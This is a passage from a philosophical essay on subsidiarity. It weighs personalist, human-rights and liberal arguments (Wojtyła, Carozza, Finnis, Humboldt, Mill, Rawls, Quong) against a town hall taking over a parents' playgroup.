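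Emptying the bins, by contrast, does little to shape the person who does it. By the same reasoning, town hall staff could clean the church hall and do the playgroup's accounts without taking much from the parents. They would have to be more careful about taking over how the parents deal with the biting, because that does more to shape them.

### Choosing badly

Suppose the parents choose a bad rule. For Wojtyła, a bad act is still the person's own, and in that limited sense she realizes herself in it. But she finds true fulfilment only in moral good, and evil amounts to nonfulfilment. In the later essay he says more bluntly that a person fulfils herself by becoming good through a good act, not merely by performing an act. He accepts that people have a right to act but denies that they have a right to do wrong.

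The town hall would not fulfil the parents by choosing well on their behalf, even if they would otherwise have chosen badly. At best it would prevent a harm to their character, and it would do so by removing the occasion on which they might have chosen well. This answers the objection that, because choosing badly does not fulfil the parents, the town hall would take nothing of value from them. Wojtyła also holds that outside pressure increases the tension between a norm and a person's freedom, whereas conviction relieves it, so someone who keeps a good rule only because she must has not yet made its goodness her own.

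The reply works only when the harm from the parents' bad choice is tolerable. If they decide to shut children who bite in a cupboard, the town hall should stop them for the children's sake, and nothing in Wojtyła rules that out. But most parental mistakes are not wicked. Fulfilment in his sense depends on moral goodness, not efficiency, so a clumsy rule made with honest care could fulfil the parents, while a shrewd one adopted to drive out an unpopular family would not. He is less clear about people who do wrong in good conscience. The essay says that acting on one's conscience fulfils a person if the conscience is true, but it does not discuss parents who are sincere but mistaken.

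### Why getting what one wants is not enough

Wojtyła distinguishes fulfilment from pleasure. He argues that pleasure happens in a person, even when she has sought it, while the happiness he calls *felicity* comes from having acted freely and in accordance with the truth about what is good. A clear conscience may be pleasant, but the pleasure is secondary. He also does not think that having many options makes anyone happy, since freedom is only a condition of felicity. Maritain is just as critical of education that encourages every impulse, which he compares to expecting fruit from a tree that nobody has pruned.

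Economists today would speak of satisfying preferences rather than of pleasure, but the same distinction applies. A preference is satisfied when the world comes to match it, however that happens. A man who wants to stop resenting his brother would get his wish if a blow to the head erased his memory of their quarrel, but he would not have forgiven his brother. Experience also shapes preferences, and a person who has never been allowed to decide much may come to prefer not deciding.

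Someone may simply want to be served, but her wanting it does not show that it is good for her. On this view, a helper who gives her everything she asks for may be failing her. Maritain says that nobody reaches fulfilment alone and that we need other people's help even in reason and virtue, so she need not manage alone. Handing over a task can be a thoughtful act, as when a father gives up his place on the rota to nurse his mother. The trouble starts when someone habitually hands over judgment itself. Wojtyła calls giving up the search for fulfilment in acting with others "conformism".

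Nobody can cure this by force, because a person forced to act for herself would only be complying again. But the people who serve her can choose how they do it. If the worn-out parents beg the town hall to take over the playgroup, it could start with the cleaning and the accounts, then ask them about the rest once they have rested.

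## Human-rights and secular versions of the argument

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, mentions neither God nor subsidiarity. Its drafters began from the "inherent dignity" of every member of the human family and left open where that dignity comes from. Carozza thinks that anyone who accepts this starting point has already accepted most of what the argument for subsidiarity requires. If so, a reader unpersuaded by papal letters or Wojtyła's account of conscience may still have reason to object when the town hall takes over the playgroup. Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, who did not argue from theology, had made a similar objection before Leo XIII wrote his letter on the condition of workers.

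### From dignity to subsidiarity in human-rights law

Carozza holds that dignity requires freedom and that people flourish only with others, so he extends the same freedom to the groups they form. If a mother's dignity requires the freedom to raise her children, and she raises them partly through a playgroup, the playgroup needs some freedom too. Because each person is unique and each community pursues its ends in its own way, a state that respects dignity should expect families and clubs to differ, and even help them do so.

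He finds the same ideas in the Declaration and in the two 1966 covenants that turned its principles into treaty obligations. The drafters put dignity first, but they also protected marriage, worship with others, trade unions and the freedom to set up schools, so they can hardly have pictured the holder of rights as a solitary individual. They required states both to leave people alone and to provide things such as education, and subsidiarity demands the same combination of restraint and help.

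The Declaration resembles subsidiarity and is compatible with it, but does not entail it. Somebody could accept every article and still think that state nurseries are the best way to secure a child's education.

Carozza is mainly interested in a conflict within human-rights law between rights that are supposed to hold everywhere and the very different ways communities live. Lawyers usually describe it as a contest between human rights and state sovereignty. He thinks sovereignty doesn't help, because it doesn't explain why a state should have latitude or where that latitude should end. Someone applying subsidiarity asks whether the local body can secure the good that the right protects and, if it can't, what help it needs.

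Countries can apply the same general principle in different reasonable ways. Carozza borrows an illustration from the legal philosopher Robert George. An architect must make the doors of a house tall enough for people to walk through, but no principle of architecture makes six feet two inches correct and six feet eight wrong. Similarly, every country should protect both press freedom and privacy, but countries may draw the line between them in different places without denying either right.

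Carozza leaves detailed tests of his principle to other work, but his discussion of treaty reservations shows how it would work. A reservation is a statement by which a state joins a treaty while exempting itself from part of it. In 1951 the International Court of Justice held that states could attach reservations to the Genocide Convention unless these defeated its object and purpose. One purpose was to bring in as many states as possible, so some flexibility served the treaty. Later, several states joined the convention on discrimination against women with reservations so broad that they left their obligations without content. A strict defender of sovereignty would have no grounds to object to these reservations, while a strict universalist would not have allowed any. On Carozza's view, a state may adapt the way it protects women's dignity, but it can't use that freedom to avoid protecting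 it.

Carozza also treats the "margin of appreciation", the leeway that the European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities before it finds a violation, as a partial expression of subsidiarity. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the court accepted Britain's conviction of the publisher of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex, although the book circulated freely in other European countries. The judges thought national authorities were better placed to decide what the protection of morals required. But this deference benefited a government and worked against, among others, any British parents who wanted their children to read the book. Subsidiarity as Carozza defines it should also require the court to ask whether the government had left to families what families could decide.

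He argues that freedom from torture allows no local variation, and that a higher body may need to step in where local politics is biased, for instance against minorities or immigrants.

### Whether courts agree on what dignity means

This argument relies heavily on dignity, but McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, concluded that the judges who invoke it mostly do not mean the same thing. He found a minimum core of three ideas: every human being has intrinsic worth, other people must respect it, and the state exists for the individual rather than the reverse. Beyond this core, he argues, judges share little understanding of what dignity requires, and its meaning varies between countries and over time. He thinks judges and litigators like the word partly because its unsettled meaning gives judges more discretion.

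One of his examples is the French ban on dwarf-throwing, a nightclub entertainment in which customers threw a man in protective clothing onto a mattress. The authorities said it violated human dignity. The man, Manuel Wackenheim, replied that his dignity lay in having a job, and took his complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, which rejected it in 2002. A later survey, *Human Dignity and the Foundations of Human Rights* (Carozza, 2020), describes similar rulings. German judges upheld a ban on peep shows to protect the dignity of women who had consented to appear in them. Yet courts in many countries also rely on dignity to protect a patient's right to make her own decisions about treatment, so judges have used the same word both to defend people's choices and to override them.

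In a reply to McCrudden, Carozza (2008) accepts that judges share no conception of dignity on the hardest questions, but he rejects the description of its core as an "empty shell". He argues that this core is enough to condemn torture, disappearances and arbitrary detention, which for much of the world are more urgent than the dilemmas of advanced medicine. He also points out that McCrudden took his cases from the most disputed areas, such as abortion and euthanasia, where agreement would be astonishing. Carozza finds the courts much more coherent on the death penalty.

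He also argues that agreement is not a test of truth. In the sixteenth century, Bartolomé de Las Casas and Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda disputed whether the indigenous peoples of the Americas were rational beings with natural rights. Las Casas was right, and the dispute did not lessen those peoples' dignity.

Carozza's arguments are stronger on both points, but the core he defends isn't enough for an argument against takeovers, because none of its three ideas implies that competent, kindly help can wrong anybody. The town hall could affirm the parents' intrinsic worth, treat them with respect, and believe that it exists for their sake, and still take over the playgroup to serve them better. An objection to this also needs the claim that respecting people includes letting them act for themselves, and the rulings on consent show that courts are divided about how far this goes.

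Carozza calls dignity a placeholder for a deeper justification that human-rights law does not supply. Maritain liked to say that the drafters could agree on the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". An intrinsic ground for subsidiarity requires that deeper justification, and Carozza relies on Finnis for it.

### Finnis and the experience machine

In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), Finnis lists seven basic goods that are worth pursuing for their own sake: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He thinks people can recognise them by reflection, without first deciding whether God exists. Practical reasonableness is the good of using one's own intelligence to choose one's actions and shape one's character. Friends and officials can help a person reason, but she loses this good if they do all the reasoning for her.

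Finnis argues that a good life involves more than pleasant experience, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person is offered the chance to spend her life floating in a tank while a machine stimulates her brain to give her any experiences she likes, such as seeming to write a great novel or make a friend. Nozick thinks that most of us would refuse, and that we would learn from this that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Finnis agrees, and says that a sensible person wants to do things, not merely have the experience of doing them, and wants to become a certain sort of person through her own free choices.

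Finnis returns to the machine when he explains subsidiarity. He argues that the proper function of an association is to help its members help themselves, or more precisely, make themselves who they are through their own commitments and efforts. In a large organisation, most of those who carry out a decision are far removed from making it, so larger associations should not take on what smaller ones can do efficiently. Human good, on his account, requires people to act as well as to receive benefits. He concedes that nobody can take the lead all the time, but argues that someone who is "never more than a cog in big wheels turned by others" misses one important aspect of well-being.

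The experience machine doesn't quite support this conclusion. People might refuse it because they distrust the tank or want their friends to be real. The parents would lose nothing of that kind if the town hall took over, since its staff would look after real children in a real hall. So the parents could consistently refuse the machine and welcome the staff.

Nozick also describes a "result machine", which fits the parents' situation better, although Finnis makes less of it. The machine would produce in the world whatever results a person's own efforts would have produced. Nozick found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". A town hall that ran the playgroup exactly as the parents would have run it would be a result machine for them, so parents' unwillingness to use one is direct evidence for an intrinsic ground for subsidiarity.

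But few people would mind giving a result machine chores such as emptying the bins. A medical researcher who refused to let it cure cancer because she wanted to find the cure herself would be acting monstrously. The thought experiment therefore supports a reason to do some things ourselves even when the results would be the same, but others' urgent needs can outweigh that reason.

The remark about the cog claims less than it seems to, because of the word "never". If the harm lies in being a cog in every part of life, the town hall can truthfully say that it hasn't made the parents into cogs, and so can the next body that takes something over. Finnis's principle is therefore easier to apply to a whole society than to one decision.

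He does apply it on that larger scale. He argues that in most times and places, justice requires that people have some opportunity to own property, including productive property, partly because ownership gives them room to use their initiative. That claim is about how a society arranges its economy, so a town could fully respect it and still absorb the playgroup.

### Humboldt on what people do under direction

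Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote *The Limits of State Action* in 1791 and 1792, although the full text appeared only after his death. He thought that the true purpose of human beings is to develop their powers as fully and harmoniously as possible, and that for this they need freedom and a variety of situations. He argued that a government that looks after its citizens' welfare tends to make them alike. It also directs them, and Humboldt held that what a person does under direction never becomes part of him, and that he does it mechanically, even if with great exactness. Humboldt suggests that the labourer who tends a garden is perhaps more truly its owner than the idler who enjoys its fruits.

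This is close to Wojtyła's idea that an act has a lasting effect on the person who performs it, but Humboldt does not rely on theology. He also cares less about whether the act is morally good than about whether it is the person's own and exercises their powers.

Humboldt also predicts that people who depend on the state's care will leave their neighbours to it too, and so lose sympathy as well as energy. This argument is instrumental, and the prediction could be false without affecting the gardener's claim.

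Humboldt would limit the state much more than Carozza, who thinks a system that abandons individuals to themselves violates subsidiarity. Humboldt wanted the state to protect its citizens from foreign enemies and from one another, and otherwise to leave their welfare alone. Under his scheme, the town hall would not lend the parents a room if the roof of the church hall fell in. He expected voluntary associations to help, and preferred them to state institutions because people can more freely form, change and leave them. He thus accepts only the negative half of subsidiarity. His early book also puts public education outside the state's proper limits, yet in 1809 he took charge of education in Prussia, where he reformed the state's schools and helped found the university in Berlin.

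### Mill on faculties that grow by use

Mill took the epigraph for *On Liberty* (1859) from Humboldt, and chapter 3 develops Humboldt's ideal of individuality. Mill argues that people exercise perception, judgment and moral preference only when they make choices, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. He writes that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty other than "the ape-like one of imitation".

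So far Mill's reason is instrumental, because choosing exercises and improves a person's judgment. He then allows that someone who lets others choose for him might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks what that person would be worth as a human being. It matters, Mill says, "not only what men do, but also what manner of men they are". He imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers. He says it would be a considerable loss to replace even the men and women of his own day with these machines, though he thought those people poor specimens of what humans could be. The work gets done either way, so this second reason passes the equal-result test and is intrinsic.

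Mill is most explicit when he discusses ways of living. He says that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of laying out his existence is the best because it is his own, not because it is the best in itself. The argument therefore requires some competence, but not much.

Mill did not expect this to convince everyone. He says people who don't want liberty for themselves need to hear what they would gain from other people having it, so he returns to instrumental reasons. He argues that original people discover new practices, and that different experiments in living show which ways of life are worth adopting.

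In chapter 5 he considers cases where the government would help people without restraining them, as when the town hall offers to run the playgroup. He gives three objections. One is that the people with an interest in a task usually do it better than officials. This is an instrumental reason, and it fails the equal-result test. Another is that every unnecessary addition to the government's power is an evil. This objection still applies if the results are equal, but it concerns the balance of power, not the parents' own growth.

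Mill's remaining objection is closest to the argument for subsidiarity. Even where officials would on average do a task better, he thinks it is often desirable for citizens to do it, "as a means to their own mental education". He mentions juries, local government and charities run by volunteers. This reason still holds in the harder version of the test, but Mill calls the task a means, so an evening course that trained the parents' judgment just as well could replace it. The argument of chapter 3 is different, because nothing equivalent could replace a person's own way of living.

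The two chapters are consistent if developing one's character is part of a good life as well as useful for it. The title of chapter 3 supports this reading by describing individuality as one of the "elements of well-being". That wording also makes individuality one element among several, and Mill, who professed to appeal only to utility in a broad sense, would weigh it against the others.

Unlike Humboldt, Mill welcomes public help. In chapter 5 he writes that a government cannot do too much to help and encourage people's own efforts. He thinks the harm begins when it tells them to stand aside and "does their work instead of them", and Pius XI made almost the same point 72 years later.

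Mill supports the playgroup less clearly than this suggests, because he feared custom as much as officials. If the parents say grace only because families in that parish always have, they haven't made a choice, and leaving the group alone does not by itself develop anyone's faculties. He might prefer that the town hall ask them why they do it. Mill, who had worked for the East India Company for over thirty years, also excluded "backward states of society" from his principle of liberty and defended despotism over such peoples if it aimed at their improvement. An argument based on developed faculties can lead to this, because someone may then judge whose faculties are developed enough. Carozza starts from a worth that every human being already has, so although he too allows intervention, he can't justify it by ranking peoples.

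| Author | What is good about acting for oneself | Is theology needed? | Do groups count in their own right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritain | A person completes through free acts what nature only sketches | Yes, for the person's final end, which is union with God | Partly: smaller societies should govern themselves, but their good must return to their members |
| Wojtyła | A person shapes herself by choosing, and is fulfilled by choosing well | Not for his account of action | No: only persons are acting subjects |
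| Carozza | A person realises her dignity through her own initiative, with others | No, though he draws on Catholic thought | Partly: they have a certain integrity, but exist to serve persons |
| Finnis | Only by acting does one fully share in human goods | No, by his own account | Partly: friendship is a basic good, but associations exist to help their members |
| Humboldt | It develops a person's powers, and what he does becomes his own | No | No: they matter as free unions of individuals |
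| Mill | It strengthens the faculties, and a life of one's own is part of well-being | No | No: they are useful as a training in judgment and cooperation |

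## Whether dignity really favours the lower level

A critic of subsidiarity can accept everything Wojtyła and Mill say about acting for oneself and still doubt that the town hall must leave the playgroup to the parents. She can agree that the parents become fuller persons by running it, and that no evening course could replace this.

Follesdal groups the six defences of subsidiarity he identifies by what they protect. Some mainly protect the local unit from outside interference. Others, which he calls person-promoting, protect the unit only so far as this serves the individuals in it. He finds these easier to justify, but also finds that they support subsidiarity less strongly. The argument from self-realization is person-promoting, so its defenders should expect it to justify less than Pius XI claimed.

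### Groups have no self to realize

Only individuals can realize themselves. A family or a firm has no will of its own to shape by choosing, so when a group decides something, some of its members may have had no part in the decision. If a father chooses his daughters' school and church and which friends they may see, a rule that keeps outsiders from interfering protects his choices and lets him override theirs.

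According to Follesdal, critics accuse subsidiarity of supporting unjust institutions such as the patriarchal family and the colonial empire. The problem goes back at least to Aristotle, who thought that households and villages joined in a city so that people could live a full human life. Okin, whom Follesdal quotes, objects that Aristotle treated women, slaves and artisans as instruments of other people's happiness.

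The political theorist Trevor Latimer has the same worry about local government. His book *Small Isn't Beautiful* argues that the drawbacks of localism are "endemic", according to a review in the Jesuit magazine America. In an interview with Stewart (2024), *Small Isn't Beautiful?*, Latimer recalled Franklin Roosevelt's remark that people had often welcomed a strong central government because they "preferred the master far away" to a smaller and crueller one nearby. He also cited Mill's warning about "local despots". Hadley Arkes, quoted in the James Wilson Institute's *Revisiting Subsidiarity* (2016), values subsidiarity but thinks that local minorities may need a more distant authority that powerful local people don't control.

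The Oxford constitutional lawyer Barber, in *The Limits of Subsidiarity*, denies that smaller groups have any automatic moral priority. Some defenders of the Catholic principle, including Cahill, say that such groups emerge naturally. Barber replies that rules create every group, including the family, and that some of these rules are laws, such as those setting out parents' duties to their children. He also thinks private groups work through a kind of moral blindness, since parents care more for their own children than for other people's, and firms profit at their competitors' expense. Barber approves of this, because families raise children better than the state would, but thinks it defensible only if the state looks after the people left outside. In the playgroup example, someone has to consider the thirteenth family, whose child didn't get a place.

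The best reply is to give up the idea that groups have selves. In *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups*, Da Silva points out that subsidiarity can be meant to serve individuals without having to apply all the way down to each person. The parents' group then has a claim because it lets twelve households agree on a common rule about biting, which they could not do separately.

When a group's claim derives from its members, it weakens if the group stifles them, so a higher body has to know what happens inside the group. Follesdal objects that the immunity theories lack "quality control" over how local authorities treat people. The higher body can check, for example, whether members can leave. Follesdal describes the old Ganda society of what is now Uganda, where the head of a tribe who was dissatisfied with the chief could withdraw from his jurisdiction, and notes that the possibility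 of exit puts pressure on a ruler to serve the local units. A girl of twelve cannot leave her family the way a singer can leave a choir, so she may need a court's protection when the singer doesn't.

The higher body can usually protect people without running the group. In Barber's example, families may decide how to educate their children but not whether to. Similarly, the town hall could make the playgroup hear complaints, and open a second group for the thirteenth family, without deciding what the children eat.

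This reply is weaker when the lower level is a firm. If a warehouse manager makes all the decisions and two hundred people carry them out, keeping the government away mainly protects the owner's initiative. A personalist should be at least as concerned about the decisions the manager has taken from the staff as about government interference.

### Taking part in a larger body

For Wojtyła, to participate is to act with others in a way that makes the act one's own. This does not require a small group. People take part in national elections, unions and churches with millions of members, and the parents could sit on a town-wide playgroup board. Even if it is good for them to take part, it does not follow that their own group should have the last word.

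Barber wants to reserve subsidiarity for dividing public power among democratic units. He had already warned in *The Limited Modesty of Subsidiarity* (2005) against equating the European treaty's principle with the Catholic one. His test is whether the people a decision will affect can take part in making it, which sometimes counts against large units. In the nineteenth century, some people in Britain wanted an imperial parliament with representatives from the whole empire. Barber thinks the scheme was unjust because the territories shared too few political questions to justify a single legislature.

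But the test can also count against small units. The citizens of a tiny state cannot shape its direction by voting if a neighbouring state or a powerful company effectively controls it. Similarly, parents who run an independent playgroup have little to decide if their landlord can close it at a week's notice. If they joined forty other playgroups to negotiate leases, they would give up some independence but might gain influence over their own playgroup.

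Barber also argues that people can take part in only about three or four democratic units before they become apathetic or lose track of which unit is responsible for what. A town that gave every decision to the smallest possible committee would soon have too few people willing to attend. For some questions, the smallest unit is a single household. If each family packs its own lunch box, parents don't have to agree on the snack, and they lose an occasion for acting together.

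Someone defending the parents can reply that people usually take part more fully in a small body. If 23 parents vote on a question and each is equally likely to vote either way, any one parent's vote breaks a tie about one time in six. Among 20,001 townspeople, it does so about one time in 177. Real voters don't choose at random, and Wojtyła thought that a father who loses the vote can still participate. But the parents do more than vote. They decide what the question is, listen to the mother of the child who was bitten, and see on Thursday whether their rule has worked. In a large body, usually only the few people on its committees do all this.

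A larger body can let more people participate by giving local committees real decisions, although it would then be practising subsidiarity internally. A weaker remedy is a right to be heard. Da Silva reports that Latimer, in *The principle of subsidiarity* (2018), reinterprets the principle to include a right of inclusion, which lets people without a voice make formal claims to one. To pass Wojtyła's test, the hearing would have to be able to change the decision. The argument from participation therefore supports making decisions where the people who live with them can influence them. That will often be in the small group, but sometimes in a federation of small groups.

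### How much worse a result may be

A council may be right to build a bypass even though it harms the people who lose their view of the fields. So even if taking over the playgroup would harm the parents, it does not follow that the town hall must never do it. Finnis (2016), in *Subsidiarity's Roots and History*, calls the intrinsic desirability of self-direction subsidiarity's deepest rationale, and says that this good deserves respect even "at the expense of some efficiency". It is difficult to say how much efficiency should be given up for it.

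Suppose a takeover by the higher body would improve the result by *g* but remove self-direction worth *d*. An efficiency rule allows the takeover whenever *g* is greater than zero, which is roughly the form Follesdal (1998) gives subsidiarity in *Survey Article*. Someone who gives weight to self-direction would allow it only if *g* is greater than *d*. An absolute rule forbids it however large *g* is.

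Finnis comes close to the absolute rule for some groups. According to Barber, Finnis thinks the state should "never" take over the formation, direction or management of associations such as the family, and should do so "only exceptionally" with trade unions and businesses. Barber agrees with another critic, Alan Bogg, that this view is attractive only if "formation, direction, or management" means little more than that people should be free to form and run associations. A court that removes a beaten child from her home is surely managing some of that family's affairs. The word "never" is therefore wrong unless such a removal doesn't count as a takeover, in which case the rule covers very little.

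Weighing *g* against *d* is more defensible, but nobody has a unit for *d*, and officials can easily overlook it. Da Silva observes that the European Union and Canada have centralised while invoking subsidiarity, and he thinks one reason is that the centre can easily show that its action is necessary and efficient. He argues that if a presumption is consistently defeated, one may doubt whether it exists.

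The town hall should help before it takes over, so it should measure *g* by comparing its own playgroup with the parents' playgroup after that help. This makes the weighing less arbitrary. If a first-aid course would bring the parents' accident record level with that of trained staff, then *g* is close to zero for safety, however bad the record was before.

It also matters who bears the loss. The parents may put up with long meetings and muddled accounts for the sake of running their own group, because they are wasting their own time and money, but they may not accept a greater risk to a child with a nut allergy for that purpose. The child would bear the risk while the benefit went mostly to the adults, and that sort of loss should count much more heavily against them.

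The value of *d* also depends on earlier takeovers. Finnis's remark about the cog applies to their total, so officials considering a tenth should take the other nine into account.

### Tasks that fulfil nobody

Pius XI's rule covers whatever the lesser body can do, whereas the argument from self-realization covers only what it is good for people to do themselves. A household can test its own drinking water, for example, but doing so does little to fulfil its members.

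Confusing the two can do harm. Follesdal notes that some scholars see the influence of Mencius's family-first teaching in the welfare systems of some East Asian countries, at least where the authorities appeal to this heritage to justify low levels of public protection. Suppose a daughter nurses her father for ten years because she is able to and nobody else is obliged to help. Caring for him may be one of the best things she ever does, but she may also lose the work and friendships in which she would have made most of her own choices. In her case, a rule that leaves tasks with whoever can do them gives her less room for self-realization.

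Defenders can answer that subsidiarity protects an opportunity without obliging anyone to use it. The daughter may ask the state for a night nurse and still decide with her father where he will live. The nurse helps her to go on caring for him and does not take over.

But someone must decide which tasks are mere chores. Latimer told Stewart that perfectionist localism, the kind based on human flourishing, offers a vision of the good life that many people cannot accept, which is one form of a wider liberal objection to perfectionism. A fixed official list of fulfilling tasks would invite this objection, and it would also be wrong in particular cases. Digging a grave is heavy manual work that a contractor can do perfectly well, but a small congregation that has always dug the graves of its own dead might lose a good deal if the council took over the job. The higher body should therefore ask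 people what a task means to them before classing it as a chore. Their answer may be wrong, but it is better evidence than the job's description. Even when a task means nothing to anyone, there may still be instrumental reasons to leave it to local people.

### The lowest able body and the proper one

The problem with "can do" bears on a dispute among Catholic scholars about what subsidiarity means. Beabout (2021), in *Catholic Social Responsibility*, gives the familiar version, that decisions should be made at the lowest social level appropriate to the issue. Brennan, in an abstract reprinted by the Acton Institute, rejects any definition based on the lowest possible level. On the rival reading, each body has its own task, and a smaller or nearer body does not take over another's task merely because it can do it.

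Russell Hittinger's American Affairs essay, *Social Pluralism and the Principle of Subsidiarity*, says that principles "do not create their own facts", and that subsidiarity presupposes certain social facts, starting with a comprehensive political community. That fits the proper-task reading, because an official can respect each body's own task only if there are already bodies with tasks of their own. He could apply the lowest-level rule even to a population with no associations, by dividing it into districts. Cahill, in *Theorizing subsidiarity*, would replace "lower" and "higher" levels with "primary" and "subsidiary" units, so that the larger body exists to serve the group whose task it is.

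The two readings can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the playgroup's helpers need training in how to handle a child who lashes out, and twelve families cannot provide it themselves. The town hall, which serves 20,000 people and is five minutes' walk away, offers a course. A national union of playgroups, which has 60,000 members and an office two hundred miles away, offers an equally good one. The playgroups founded the union to train their helpers, and they pay for it.

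On the lowest-level reading, the town hall should train the helpers, because it is the smaller and nearer of the two bodies able to do so. On the proper-task reading, the union should, because its members set it up to train helpers. A town hall that insisted on running its own training course would be following the lowest-level rule while taking over the union's work. The example also helps explain why Latimer, Cahill and Da Silva all doubt that "higher" and "lower" have a clear meaning, since the town hall and the union do not belong to a single hierarchy.

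The proper-task reading also has a weakness, since somebody must decide what each body's task is. Ballor, writing for the Acton Institute, quotes Ken Endo, who describes the Catholic view as one in which every part of society has its "proper" place and is harmoniously subordinate to the state. A government that sees society this way may assign the places itself, as Austria's did in 1934. And if Barber is right that rules create every group, nobody can settle which tasks belong to a family or a union just by appealing to nature.

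Defenders can rely instead on what a group does for its members. Da Silva would ask whether a group has a valid claim to authority, how far that claim extends, and whether the group can achieve the purpose that justifies its authority. He would turn to a more capable group only if the first one failed. The Acton Institute's *No size or space in subsidiarity* says that subsidiarity is about recognising which organisations further "human personality", and that under common conditions this tends to favour smaller ones.

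Read this way, dignity favours the body through which the people concerned choose, whether or not that is the lower level. In the example this is probably the union, because the parents belong to it and chose its purpose. But if the union had become a distant office that sent out instructions, while the town hall planned its course with the parents, their dignity would be a reason to choose the town hall.

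### The presumption that remains

These objections still leave a rebuttable presumption in favour of the people who live with a decision and the group through which they make it. To take over their task, a higher body must show either that the group, even with help, would do it so much worse that the difference outweighs what its members would lose, or that the group seriously mistreats its members or other people. For the reasons that Wojtyła and Mill gave, the presumption is strongest for tasks that form character and judgment, such as deciding how to treat a child who bites. It is weak for the playgroup's accounts, and for testing the water the only grounds left for local control are instrumental.

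In *Subsidiarity and the Allocation of Governmental Powers*, Da Silva argues that the principle of subsidiarity gives little guidance alone, because who should have which powers really depends on the interests behind it. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015), in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle*, conclude that appeals to it do not fully resolve some disputes, such as those over human rights. On this view, the town hall might as well weigh the parents' self-direction against the children's safety directly.

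Without a presumption in favour of the lower level, officials could still count the parents' loss, but they would probably forget to, because a budget shows what the staff cost and not what the parents lose. Yann Allard-Tremblay, whom Da Silva cites, thinks that appeals to subsidiarity prompt people to discuss reasons that should have counted anyway. The presumption does not settle who judges whether a takeover is justified, and *The inherently political nature of subsidiarity* criticises accounts of the principle that assume a non-partisan answer.

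Latimer accepts local decisions in some cases, so his disagreement with a modest defender of subsidiarity is mainly about the starting presumption. When Stewart suggested that central tyranny is a worse danger than local chaos, Latimer replied that without evidence or a compelling argument he could only "see symmetry" between them. He may well be right about much of public administration, but the two sides are not symmetrical when the decision is how to bring up a child. If the town hall makes that decision, the parents lose it immediately, while any better result is only a forecast. The town hall can still be justified in taking over, but only if the forecast is reliable enough.

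## The liberal objection to building rules on an ideal of the good life

Suppose the council passes a bylaw that the town may not take over any service that residents run competently for themselves. The preamble gives the personalist reason that people become fuller persons through their own choices and acts. Most of the playgroup parents are delighted, but one father belongs to a religious community that prizes obedience, and he thinks modern people make far too much of choosing. A mother who plays the cello sees minding toddlers as work that somebody has to do, and she would happily let the town do it. Both parents have to live under a bylaw whose justification they don't accept.

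Perfectionism is the view that public rules may rest on an ideal of the good human life, as this bylaw does. Mang (2015), in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*, defines it more strongly, as the idea that the state should promote the good life, and defends a moderate version. Liberals usually worry about governments that do too much, but they can also object to this bylaw, which only restrains the town. For the sake of an ideal the cellist doesn't share, it denies her a town playgroup she would have voted for.

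### Rawls and public reason

The American philosophers Charles Larmore and John Rawls developed the main liberal alternative to perfectionism, and Rawls gave his fullest account of this alternative in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) starts by observing that people who live under free institutions normally come to hold conflicting but reasonable views about religion, morality and what makes life worth living. He calls these views comprehensive doctrines and does not expect argument to reconcile them. Yet citizens share the power to make laws for one another, in a society they enter by birth and leave only by death, so they need to know what kinds of reasons they can fairly give each other.

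Rawls answers with a criterion of reciprocity. Anyone who proposes terms of cooperation must believe that the others could reasonably agree to them as free equals, without being dominated or manipulated. Understanding the reasons for the terms isn't enough. Michael Servetus, whom the Geneva authorities burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, and the cellist can understand the preamble, but that doesn't mean either could reasonably agree.

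Public reason requires shared rules to have a justification that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their idea of the good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* connects this requirement with the thought that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral or political authority.

For Rawls, a personalist cannot satisfy this requirement by leaving out the theology, as Mill and Humboldt do. He distinguishes public reason from secular reason because a secular philosophy of life is also a comprehensive doctrine, and he thinks such doctrines are too broad to serve as shared political reasons. The cellist has no more reason to accept Mill's ideal of individuality than to accept Wojtyła's account of fulfilment.

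Nussbaum (2011), in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism*, makes a similar case against liberals who base political principles on autonomy. Her examples are Isaiah Berlin and Joseph Raz, who both derive their principles from controversial doctrines about value and the good life. She argues that a government shows disrespect when it founds its principles on one contested ideal, because it ranks the citizens who hold that ideal above those who don't, even if it leaves everybody free to live as they like.

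Applied to subsidiarity, the argument is that self-realization is an ideal of the good life that some reasonable people reject, while a rule that binds everyone needs a reason that all reasonable people could accept. On this view, the personalist ground cannot justify such a rule, even if personalism is true. The council could still defend its bylaw on instrumental grounds, such as the parents' knowledge of their own children, but these fail the equal-result test.

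How much this objection affects subsidiarity depends on which rules need public reasons. Rawls requires them for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. A treaty or constitution that divides powers would probably qualify, while a bylaw about playgroups might not. Jonathan Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) extends the requirement in principle to every exercise of political power, so the council would need a public reason for the bylaw too.

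### The charge of paternalism

Quong also thinks that perfectionist policies are usually paternalistic. On his definition, a person acts paternalistically when she tries to benefit someone partly because she judges that he won't manage his own good well if left to himself. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, repeats one of Quong's examples. A woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes a conference paper, because she expects him to watch football otherwise. Her offer isn't coercive, but it is paternalistic because she doesn't trust him to use the evening well.

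Quong told Marshall in the interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection* that treating competent adults this way is presumptively wrong because it conflicts with their status as free and equal persons. He accepts that strong enough reasons can override this presumption, and he does not apply it to young children.

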